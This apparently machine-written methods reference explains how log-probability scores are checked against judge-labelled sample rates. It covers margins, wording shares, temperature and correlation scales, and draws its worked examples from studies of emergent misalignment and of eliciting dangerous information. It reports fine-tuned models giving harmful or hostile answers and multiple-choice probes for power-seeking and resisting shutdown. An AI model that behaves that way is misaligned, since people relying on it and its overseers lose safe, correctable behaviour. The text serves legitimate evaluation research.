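# Study designs for correlating log-probability scores with labelled generations

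## What is correlated with what

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the step. A log-probability score uses the same probabilities to measure how likely the model is to produce a text that a researcher chose in advance. These scores take little compute, and researchers often use them as a proxy for how often the model shows some behaviour when it writes freely, which is slow to measure. To check the proxy, they sample generations, label them and correlate the labels with the score. The meaning of the correlation depends on whether the data points are prompts, whole models or stages of one training run.

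### From next-token probabilities to a score

The next-token probabilities multiply into the probability of a whole text. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y$ of $T$ tokens, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, write this as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give a text with probability 0.02. For a paragraph the product is vanishingly small, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns it into a sum:

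$$L(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The summed log-probability is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more probable text. It is measured in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72. The three-token example comes to −3.91 nats.

A researcher can score text that the model did not write. The researcher feeds the model the prompt followed by the chosen text, called the target completion, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that text given everything before it. The sixth token is scored given the actual first five, even if the model strongly favoured a different fifth token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, scores every position in one pass through the model.

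Every added token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, so long targets tend to score worse than short ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, therefore divide by the number of tokens:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\, L(y \mid x).$$

In the example, this length-normalised log-probability is −1.30. Exponentiating $L$ gives the chance of sampling exactly that text, but exponentiating $q$ gives a typical per-token probability, which is not the chance of any event.

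A further difficulty is that a text can become more probable for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives a clear case with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on a harmless mixture of four subjects raised the summed log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 115 nats. It also raised that of the matching aligned answers, by 77. The usual remedy is to subtract. With $y^{+}$ a completion that shows the behaviour and $y^{-}$ a matched one that does not, the log-probability margin is

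$$m(x) = L(y^{+} \mid x) - L(y^{-} \mid x).$$

Nadaf matches the two answers for length and averages the margin over a set of prompts. Haseeb and Tahir instead subtract the length-normalised values and report how far the difference has moved from the original model's. Subtraction does not remove everything unrelated to the behaviour. In Nadaf, the margin rose by 38 nats after a harmless fine-tune, compared with 44 after fine-tuning on a mixture of bad advice and insecure code across four subjects. A margin is also relative, so it can be large and positive even when both completions are so improbable that the model would never write either.

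### The behaviour rate and the observed rate

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the quantity that the score is meant to stand in for, under the name elicitation probability. Let $B(o)$ equal 1 if an output $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour rate of a model on prompt $x$ is the expected value of $B$ over sampled outputs:

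$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[B(o)] = \sum_{o\,:\,B(o)=1} p(o \mid x).$$

The probability that a model shows a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would count as showing it. A target completion supplies one term of that sum, so its score and the behaviour's rate can diverge even without measurement error.

Nobody can add up all those terms, so researchers estimate the rate. They sample $n$ outputs, attach a label $b_k$ of 0 or 1 to each, and take the share of ones:

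$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} b_k.$$

This observed rate differs from the behaviour rate by the luck of the draw and by any mistakes in the labels.

### How a judge produces the labels

The labels usually come from a judge, a second language model that grades each output against written instructions. Many of the worked examples concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as 6,000 pieces of insecure code, starts to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. It largely disappeared when the same code came with the explanation that it was for a security course.

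*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows the common protocol. The model answers eight open-ended questions fifty times each, including one about what it would do as world leader. GPT-4o then grades every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text that might otherwise be counted as misaligned.

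The grade often differs from the number the judge writes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) averages all the numbers the judge could have written as its first token, weighted by the judge's probability for each. A judge that gives 20 and 40 about equal probability therefore produces a grade near 30. These probabilities are separate from the log-probability score of the model under test. The judge's instructions describe the grades 0, 50 and 100 in words. For dangerous requests, 0 means actionable harmful detail and 100 means an answer that could enable no harm, and the judge can return a separate mark for a refusal.

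Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on unusual aesthetic preferences and sampled 150 answers to each of eight prompts, 1,200 in all. The judge rated 918 as coherent and 54 of those as misaligned, an observed misalignment rate of 5.88% (54/918). Haseeb and Tahir divide by all generations, coherent or not, which would give 4.5% (54/1,200) here.

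The minimum coherence grade also varies. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) keeps every answer with a coherence grade of 30 or more, while Haseeb and Tahir require 70. The studies below all count an answer as misaligned if its alignment or behaviour grade is under 30, but they differ in most other respects.

| Study | Prompts and generations | Judge | Coherence required |
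|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena | 8 prompts, 50 each | GPT-4o | above 50 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 8 prompts, 150 each | GPT-4o mini | above 50 |
| *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* | 100 per question, fewer for deception questions | GPT-4o | 30 or more |
| Nadaf | 8 prompts, 50 each; a wider set, 4 each | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 50 or more |
| Haseeb and Tahir | 168 prompts, 8 each | a DeepSeek model | 70 or more |
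| Domingues and colleagues | up to 3,202 prompts, 10 per free-form prompt | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 mini | above 50 |

If published rates from such studies were pooled and correlated with a score, the correlation would partly reflect differences in protocol. For the same reason, Nadaf refuses to compare rates from two of his own measurement campaigns.

### One table, three ways to slice it

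The data for any of these checks fit in one table. Let $i$ index prompts, $m$ models, $c$ checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training) and $k$ repeated samples. Each sample has a label $b_{imck}$. The score $s_{imc}$ has no $k$ index because a fixed target's log-probability is the same each time one computes it. Averaging the labels over $k$ gives an observed rate $\hat r_{imc}$ to compare with each score.

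An across-prompt correlation fixes the model and the checkpoint and pairs $s$ with $\hat r$ for each prompt. An across-model correlation first averages both quantities over the prompts, so that each model contributes one point. An across-checkpoint correlation also averages over the prompts, but each point is a checkpoint from a single training run. A pooled correlation treats every combination of model, checkpoint and prompt as a point and ignores which points share a model, checkpoint or prompt.

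These choices can reverse the answer. In the following invented data, each cell holds a margin in nats and an observed rate.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6, 10% | −4, 20% | −2, 30% | −4, 20% |
| Model B | −5, 5% | −3, 15% | −1, 25% | −3, 15% |
| Model C | −4, 0% | −2, 10% | 0, 20% | −2, 10% |

In every row, the rate rises with the margin, but in the last column the models with higher margins misbehave less often. A researcher who had data only on Model A would trust the margin, while one who used it to choose the safest of the three models would pick the one that misbehaves most often. If the rows were three checkpoints of one run, the margin would rise during training while the behaviour became rarer.

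The correlation can also be computed over repeated samples from one prompt, but not when the target is fixed, because the score never changes. Zenn and Geiping can compute it because they score the sampled answers themselves, correlating each answer's log-probability with whether the answer is correct. The correlation was often positive across the questions of a benchmark, but they found no consistent correlation among repeated answers to the same question. Their study is related to the designs here but isn't one of them, because it concerns correctness and scores text that the model wrote. It does show that correlations in real data can differ between levels, as they do in the invented table.

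### The correlation coefficients

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, from −1 to +1:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)(\hat r_j - \bar{\hat r})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\hat r_j - \bar{\hat r})^2}}.$$

In the table above, the correlation is +1 along each row and −1 down the column of means. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it measures only how consistently the two quantities rise together, whatever the shape of the curve. This suits comparing a log-probability with a rate, because a log-probability has no lower bound and a rate must lie between 0 and 1.

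Some researchers skip the rate and correlate the score directly with yes/no labels. Pearson's formula with the label coded as 0 or 1 then reduces to the point-biserial coefficient,

$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar s_1 - \bar s_0}{\sigma_s} \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_0$ are the mean scores of the two groups, $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of all scores and $\pi$ the share of ones. Its ceiling depends on how common the behaviour is. If the scores follow a bell curve and separate the two groups perfectly, the coefficient still reaches only about 0.80 when half the labels are ones, and about 0.47 when 5% are. A value of 0.4 can therefore be poor for a common behaviour and close to the best possible for a rare one.

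### Why use a stand-in, and why check it

The most obvious reason to use log-probability scores instead of labelled generations is that they take less compute. Domingues and colleagues evaluated 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning dataset, and each of their two judges had to grade about five million responses. They say they stopped at ten samples per prompt because of the compute needed for generation. Scoring the same prompts would take one forward pass per target completion, or two for a margin, and no judge.

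Sampling can fail altogether when a behaviour is rare. If a model shows a behaviour once in a thousand generations, fifty samples will contain no case of it about 95% of the time, so prompts that differ widely in risk will often have the same observed rate of zero. Jones and colleagues wanted to use a few hundred queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands, which requires telling small probabilities apart. For most of their experiments they used the log-probability of one specific harmful output, or of a revealing keyword within it. They note that the log-probability of a specific output is efficient to compute but "may not reflect the actual likelihood" of useful instructions, and that repeated sampling comes closer to measuring what they want to know.

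*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, to see which of the two habits it was picking up. To detect small changes during training, it tracked the log-probabilities of ten fixed responses, each showing only one of the habits, as a more sensitive measure than free generation.

Nadaf's difficulty was that his model rarely misbehaves, and he gives three reasons for using the margin as his main measure. First, his judge used only about ten distinct alignment grades, so a cut-off at 30 mostly counted how often it wrote one particular number. Second, the margin is differentiable, so a researcher can ask how a single training step would change it. Third, the judged rates did not distinguish models trained on insecure code from models trained on the same code with an educational framing.

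After 375 training steps, the average margin had risen by 39.5 nats with insecure code and by 35.0 with educational code, the order that earlier work on emergent misalignment would predict. The judge ranked the models the opposite way, marking between 2% and 5% of answers as misaligned in the three insecure-code runs and between 6% and 8% in the three educational ones. These rates rest on eight questions and have wide intervals, so the reversal may be noise, although it appeared in every pair of runs. The margin may reflect a disposition that the judge is too coarse to detect, but it may equally reflect something that never affects what the model writes. Haseeb and Tahir say their version of the margin "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". Greater sensitivity alone cannot settle this, because the score also has to agree with labelled generations in some setting where both can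 be measured well.

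## Why a score can differ from the behaviour rate without any noise

With unlimited samples and a judge that never erred, the observed rate would equal the behaviour rate, but its correlation with a log-probability score could still be weak or even negative.

### One wording out of many

The behaviour rate is the sum of the probabilities of every response that shows the behaviour, and a target completion supplies only one term. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds such a sum with a program that searches the tree of possible responses, taking the most probable branches first, and checks each complete response against a fixed criterion. The total probability of the responses that have passed so far is a lower bound on the sum, and one minus the total for those that have failed is an upper bound. A score on a single target gives a lower bound with just one term. The target must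 be a complete response for this to hold, because a model can open with a harmful sentence and then retract it.

The gap between the bound and the true rate can vary from prompt to prompt, so the score can rank prompts in the wrong order. In this invented example, Prompt B elicits the behaviour six times as often as Prompt A but has a lower score.

| | Target wording | All other wordings that show the behaviour | Behaviour rate | Score (nats) |
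|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2% | 3% | 5% | −3.91 |
| Prompt B | 0.5% | 29.5% | 30% | −5.30 |

Let $w(x)$ be the target's share of the behaviour, meaning the probability that the model uses exactly this wording given that it shows the behaviour at all. It is 40% for Prompt A and 1.7% for Prompt B. The score then splits into two parts:

$$L(y^{+} \mid x) = \log r(x) + \log w(x).$$

The first part is what the researcher wants to know. The second depends on the choice of wording, and the correlation depends on how much it varies. If $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations of $\log r$ and $\log w$ across the data points, and $c$ is the correlation between the two, the score correlates with the log of the rate at

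$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r + c\,\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_w^2 + 2c\,\sigma_r\sigma_w}}.$$

If the share is constant, $\rho$ is 1. If it varies independently of the rate, with twice the spread, $\rho$ is 0.45. If $c$ is −0.8 with the same spread, $\rho$ is −0.45, so theory alone does not guarantee even a positive correlation. This could happen if the prompts that elicit the behaviour most often also elicit it in the greatest variety of forms, which would leave each single wording a smaller share.

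The score can differ more from the behaviour rate when the target is long. Rates between 0.1% and 100% span only 6.9 nats on the log scale, while the log-probability of a paragraph can vary by tens of nats. Most of that variation must then come from the target's share of the behaviour's probability, or from differences between rates that are too low to observe.

Researchers first studied the problem in multiple-choice tests. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same finite probability, so a correct answer can score below a wrong one because the model has put some of its probability on unlisted synonyms. They proposed reweighting each option by how likely it is in that kind of task regardless of the specific question, which improved accuracy on a variety of datasets. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer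 Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that synonyms cannot change the top choice if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if those options have 50% and 30% and unlisted strings have 15%, adding the full 15% to the second option would only raise it to 45%. Open-ended answers almost never meet this condition, since nearly all of the probability is on texts that nobody listed.

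*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect paraphrases to have similar probabilities, because they are rarely equivalent in meaning and encode different amounts of information. The probability of one paraphrase therefore may not represent the rest.

Adding up the probabilities of several targets raises the lower bound but still leaves most wordings out. Importance sampling can in principle cover all of them. The researcher draws responses from a second model $g$ that shows the behaviour often, and weights each by how much more or less likely the tested model is to write it:

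$$r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim g(\cdot \mid x)}\!\left[B(o)\,\frac{p(o \mid x)}{g(o \mid x)}\right].$$

This is exact if $g$ can produce every response that counts, though the weights may vary so much that the estimate needs many samples. Jones and colleagues suggest it as future work. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes the propensity bound, a related lower bound that the speaker's team obtains by sampling from a separate proposal model. Both approaches take more compute than the score, which was attractive because it took little.

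### Three proxies in one study

Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins for the probability that a query elicits harmful information. They covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each, and removed any query that already contained the answer.

The first proxy is the probability of one short, specific sentence containing the information. It misses correct answers phrased in any other way, including a sentence that gives the same facts in a different order. The second is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the words before it. It takes just as little compute and gives higher probabilities, but it assumes an adversary who can write the beginning of the model's answer. The third is the share of sampled outputs that contain the keyword anywhere, which takes by far the most compute.

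The second proxy leaves out the step at which a safety-trained model usually refuses. Suppose the model begins the harmful sentence once in a million attempts, but completes it correctly 80% of the time when it does. The second proxy is then 0.8, although the model almost never gives the information unprompted. It is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge than of its usual behaviour. The third proxy would count a refusal that mentions the keyword as a success.

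Jones and colleagues report how well each proxy can be forecast, meaning how accurately the highest values in a small set of queries predict the highest value in a much larger one. They do not report how the proxies compare on the same queries and model. For the probability of a specific sentence, forecasts of the worst query were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. For repeated sampling, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. These errors aren't comparable, because the sampling test used a different model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and fewer queries, and because sentence probabilities can be far smaller than any rate that 100 or 500 samples can detect. Even if two proxies could both be forecast perfectly, they could rank the queries in opposite orders. The study therefore supports extrapolating each proxy to larger numbers of queries,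 but provides little evidence on whether the proxies that need less compute can replace repeated sampling.

For misaligned actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, they avoided the wording problem by asking questions with two options and measuring the probability of the misaligned option's letter, since a letter has no synonyms. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

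### Borrowed targets and matched completions

Researchers often take target completions from another model or write them by hand. The tested model may then give a target low probability because of its punctuation, length or phrasing, regardless of how often the model shows the behaviour. Small differences per token add up: if one model assigns 0.1 nats more per token than another to a certain style, a 100-token target in that style scores 10 nats higher under the first model, making it about 22,000 times as probable.

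A model assigns lower log-probability to a target whose style differs from its own, and the effect of this penalty on a correlation depends on the study design. Targets from a single writer carry a similar penalty across one model's prompts, and a constant penalty does not affect a correlation. Across models, the penalty varies with each model's style, and a target sampled from one of the compared models favours that model. Across checkpoints, the penalty can change whenever the training data resemble the targets in style. A margin between two completions cancels much of the penalty if the same writer produced both. If the misaligned completion came from a fine-tuned model and the aligned one from the original, the margin partly measures which of those two models the tested model resembles.

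A margin also has two ways to rise. Suppose a model gives a particular harmless answer 10% of the time, and training leads it to phrase the same harmless answer differently, so that the original wording falls to 0.1%. The margin rises by 4.6 nats although the model is no more likely to misbehave. It can even rise while the misaligned completion becomes less probable, provided the aligned one falls faster. The same decomposition as before shows why. If $w^{+}$ is the target's share of the responses that show the behaviour and $w^{-}$ the matched completion's share of those that do not, then

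$$m(x) = \log\frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)} + \log\frac{w^{+}(x)}{w^{-}(x)}.$$

The first term is the log-odds of the behaviour. The second has to do only with wording.

The identity allows a rough check on Nadaf's insecure-code models, whose margin rose by 39.5 nats while the judged rate ended between 2% and 5%. If the whole rise had come from the log-odds, the rate before training would have been below one in a billion billion. It is much more plausible that most of the rise came from changes in wording. The margin could still be useful, since the wording may change along with the behaviour, but the 39.5-nat rise cannot be read as a change in the odds of misbehaving. Publishing the two log-probabilities separately, as Nadaf did for his harmless mixture, at least shows which completion's probability changed.

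### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is then an average over all the chains $z$ the model might have written:

$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,p(y \mid x, z)\,].$$

The obvious shortcut is to sample one chain and take the log-probability of the answer after it. On average this gives too low a value, because the mean of a set of logarithms is never above the logarithm of the mean. Suppose half the chains lead to the answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.001. The true log-probability is −0.80, but single chains average −3.51. Using $N$ chains and taking the logarithm after averaging reduces the error:

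$$\hat L_N(y \mid x) = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, z_i).$$

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, show how large the error can be. They trained models with three billion parameters to reason before answering, using various rewards based on the probability of the known correct answer. For comparison, they trained a model to answer without reasoning first. The table gives results for a Llama model on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The log-probabilities are per token of the correct answer. The last column is the share of correct answers when sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

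| Training | One chain | 32 chains | Correct when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability as reward | −0.79 | −0.68 | 34.7% |
| Log-probability per token as reward | −0.81 | −0.69 | 34.8% |
| Average token probability as reward | −1.08 | −0.77 | 38.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer as reward | −1.97 | −1.32 | 41.4% |
| Direct answers, no chain | −0.97 | no chains to average | 10.0% |

With one chain, the model trained on average token probability appears worse than the one that answers directly (−1.08 against −0.97). With 32 chains it appears better (−0.77). The same reversal occurred for both Llama and Qwen models on DeepScaleR, a second set of mathematics problems. The error also differs between rows, from 0.11 to 0.65 nats per token, because it grows as the answer's probability varies more from chain to chain. Adding more prompts would not average out this error, so it would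 bias an across-model correlation against particular models. On long written proofs, most of the rewards shortened the chains to about ten tokens, and the two estimates then agreed to three decimal places.

Scoring the answer without a chain avoids averaging over chains, but it tests the model in a condition it does not normally work in. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before any training, the correct answer was more probable directly after the question than after a chain the model had written itself. Averaging over chains requires sampling, so the score takes more compute than a single forward pass and varies from one computation to the next.

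### The choice of scale

Among the four models in the table that reason, the order by log-probability with 32 chains is exactly the reverse of the order by correct answers, though the top two are too close to separate on either measure. The answers are short and the grading is by exact match, so neither paraphrases nor judge errors can explain much of this. The main reason is that the success rate averages probabilities over questions, while the score averages their logarithms, so confident errors lower the score much more than the success rate. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.99 on half the questions and one in a million on the rest succeeds 49.5% of the time, with a mean log-probability of −6.9. A model that gives it with probability 0.3 on every question succeeds 30% of the time but has a mean of −1.2.

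Switching between probabilities and log-probabilities can also change the sign of a correlation computed on the same data. For the untrained Llama model, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 MATH questions and correlated the length of the chain with the probability of the correct answer after it. Averaged over questions, Pearson's coefficient was negative with log-probabilities and slightly positive with raw probabilities. Spearman's coefficient within each question would have been the same on both scales, because taking a logarithm preserves order. It can still differ between the scales when values are averaged over prompts, because models can rank differently by average log-probability than by average probability.

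The two decompositions suggest comparing a single target's log-probability with the log of the rate, and a margin with the log-odds. In both cases, if the wording shares stayed constant, the points would lie on a straight line with slope 1. The choice between log rate and log-odds hardly matters for rare behaviours, since at a rate of 5% they are −3.00 and −2.94. It matters more for common behaviours, since between 90% and 99% the log rate rises by 0.1 and the log-odds by 2.4.

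The raw rate suits neither score. If four prompts have rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and a score tracks the log of the rate perfectly, Pearson's coefficient is 1 on the log scale but 0.82 on the raw scale, where the 10% prompt dominates. Jones and colleagues use a fourth scale, $-\log(-\log r)$, because extreme-value theory suggests that its highest values grow predictably with the number of queries. This scale compresses differences among very small rates, which is suitable for forecasting the worst case but gives no particular reason to use it for correlations with log-probabilities.

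All the logarithmic scales fail when a prompt produces no cases, since the log of zero is minus infinity. Dropping those prompts removes the low end of the range, where a log-probability score is supposed to be most useful. Researchers commonly add half a case and half a non-case to every count instead, but the result then depends on the sample size. Zero out of 50 becomes 0.98%, or −4.6 on the log scale, and zero out of 500 becomes 0.10%, or −6.9. When there are many zeros, Pearson's coefficient largely reflects that arbitrary constant. Spearman's treats the zeros as ties, so it can't measure whether a score orders them correctly. Jones and colleagues sampled more when cases were rare. If fewer than ten queries for a substance had produced a case after 100 outputs each, they drew 500.

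A regression on the counts needs no added constant. It treats the number of cases out of $n$ as a binomial draw whose log-odds are $a + b\,m(x)$, so it can use a count of zero directly, and a zero is more informative when $n$ is larger. The slope $b$ is also easier to interpret than a correlation. Constant wording shares would produce a slope near 1, while a slope near 0.1 would mean that ten nats of margin correspond to only one nat in the log-odds of the behaviour.

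## Choosing the temperature and the number of generations per prompt

The decompositions in the previous section assume that the software samples from the same probabilities used to compute the score. But researchers and companies often adjust those probabilities before each draw, which changes the behaviour rate. Researchers also take a limited number of samples, which adds noise.

### Temperature and truncation

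Temperature, written $\tau$, controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Before each draw, the software raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and divides by the total, so that the results again add up to one:

$$p_\tau(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau}}{Z_\tau(x, y_{<t})}, \qquad Z_\tau(x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau},$$

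where $v$ is a token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.5 the software squares the probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 end up at 0.94 and 0.06. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. A temperature of zero conventionally means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

Top-p truncation removes improbable tokens by keeping only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, and rescaling their probabilities. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of top-ranked tokens instead.

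At temperature 1 with no truncation, the probability of sampling a text $y$ is exactly $e^{L(y \mid x)}$, so the score and the observed rate refer to the same distribution. Haseeb and Tahir sampled this way, with temperature and top-p both at 1.0, but they stopped each response at 600 tokens and so could not count anything that would have appeared later.

### How a lower temperature can reorder prompts

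Suppose the first token of a response determines whether the model shows the behaviour. On Prompt A, one first token leads to the behaviour, with probability 0.4, and one leads to a refusal, with probability 0.6. On Prompt B, six first tokens lead to the behaviour, with probability 0.1 each, and one leads to a refusal, with probability 0.4. The behaviour rates depend on the settings as follows.

| Setting | Prompt A | Prompt B |
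|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 |

At temperature 0.5, the rate on Prompt A is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. On Prompt B, each of the six openings shrinks to 0.01 while the refusal shrinks only to 0.16, so the rate is 0.06/0.22, or 0.27. The two prompts swap rank at a temperature of about 0.55. Greedy decoding always produces the refusal because it is the most probable single token on both prompts, even though most of the probability on Prompt B belongs to the behaviour. Truncation can have the opposite effect to lowering the temperature, since a top-p of 0.55 eliminates the behaviour on Prompt A but not on Prompt B.

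A log-probability score ranks Prompt A first. Its single opening scores −0.92 nats, while each opening on Prompt B scores −2.30, and the margins over the refusal are −0.41 and −1.39 respectively. This ranking matches the behaviour rates at temperature 0.5 but not at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature favours behaviour that the model expresses in one dominant wording over behaviour spread across several wordings, and a score based on a single target also measures only one wording. The correlation can therefore improve at low temperature without the score measuring the model's own distribution any better.

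The reordering happens because the software renormalises the probabilities separately at each token. Under temperature $\tau$, the log-probability of a complete text becomes

$$\log p_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{\tau} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_\tau(x, y_{<t}).$$

The first term only rescales the score, but the second depends on how widely the model spreads its probability at each position, which differs between prompts and between responses to the same prompt. Zenn and Geiping point out that sampling at a low temperature therefore generally differs from raising the probabilities of complete texts to a power. The two match only if the normalising constants are the same after every prefix the model can reach.

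For example, a model might begin with "Sure" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. If "Sure" leads to ten equally likely continuations and "No" to one, each complete "Sure" response has probability 0.06 and the "No" response has 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of complete texts and renormalising would reduce the share of "Sure" responses to 18%. Sampling token by token at temperature 0.5 raises it to 69%, because the temperature changes the first token's probabilities before they are divided among the continuations.

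This problem is mostly absent for questions with two single-token answers. Both answers follow the same prefix, so the normalising constant cancels and the temperature divides the log-odds between them by $\tau$. The order of the prompts by log-odds is therefore the same at every temperature above zero, as is a Spearman correlation computed from the exact probabilities.

### Matching the settings to the purpose

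To test whether a score reflects the model's own distribution, researchers should sample at temperature 1 without truncation. At any other setting, a weak correlation might come from the sampling procedure rather than the choice of target.

If the goal is to predict how a product behaves at, say, temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, the generations should use those settings. The score can use them too. Applying the temperature to each target token needs only the forward pass that produces the ordinary log-probabilities. Truncation is more awkward, because a single target token outside the permitted set gives the whole target a probability of zero and a log-probability of minus infinity.

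Sampling at both temperature 1 and the product's settings helps to explain why a score fails to correlate with the rate. If the score correlates with the rate only at temperature 1, decoding is the cause. If it correlates at neither setting, the target's wording or noise in the labels is a more likely cause.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, measured how often five models made a particular choice by reading token probabilities instead of sampling repeatedly. They showed each model pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, with the single token "1" or "2" as the answer. They set the temperature to 1.0 on the hosted models so that the returned values would match the unscaled distribution. The hosted models returned only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, but the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average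 in every model.

The temperature mattered here even though the answers were single tokens. One of their tests required the model to favour the same ranking of violations with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. A choice with probability 0.75 at temperature 1 fails this test, but at temperature 0.5 its probability would be 0.9 and it would pass. Only 8 of 60 sets of choices passed, and a lower temperature could have raised that number without any change in the models.

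In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested how well hosted language models predict people's choices in a two-stage reward game, compared with Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on millions of human decisions. Log-probabilities were not consistently available, so they estimated choice probabilities by calling each model 150 times at temperature 0 for each of 300 decisions and counting how often its answer matched the person's.

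If greedy decoding had been deterministic, every estimate would have been 0 or 1. The calls did vary, and Da Pelo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. The resulting frequencies measure how often variation in the system changes the preferred answer, not the model's probability of giving it. Without this variation, a model that favours one option by 51% to 49% would answer the same way every time, as would a model that favours it by 99% to 1%. Making more calls would measure the frequencies more precisely, but they still wouldn't be estimates of the model's probability. Da Pelo and colleagues caution that their figures are not strictly comparable with Centaur's, which come directly from token probabilities.

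### What current software returns

A returned log-probability may or may not reflect the temperature. By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, returns log-probabilities computed before temperature scaling and any penalties. The "processed_logprobs" setting returns them after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. According to the documentation, the default differs from that of vLLM's earlier engine, so a study should record the version and the log-probability setting as well as the temperature. Otherwise two researchers could score the same target on the same model and get different numbers.

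To score a fixed target, a researcher asks the program for the log-probabilities of text in the prompt. The program then processes the full prompt again without using its cache of earlier computations. Scoring ten targets after one long prompt therefore requires processing that prompt ten times.

The comparison needs control over temperature and access to log-probabilities, but commercial services increasingly withhold one or both. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither custom temperature and top-p values nor log-probabilities. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* state that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude 5 Sonnet no longer support temperature, top-p or top-k, and warn that the service ignores these parameters. A script that requests temperature 1 may therefore run without an error, and the researcher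 may report a setting that had no effect.

Access to log-probabilities can also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. Wasson and colleagues obtained them from GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports receiving an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

Even if a service returns log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, researchers can score a one-token answer but not an arbitrary paragraph, because many of the paragraph's tokens may fall outside the list. Most of the designs in this reference therefore require a model whose weights researchers can run themselves. With a closed model, they can still measure how often a behaviour occurs at the provider's settings, but they would have to compute the score with a different model.

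### How reliable an observed rate is

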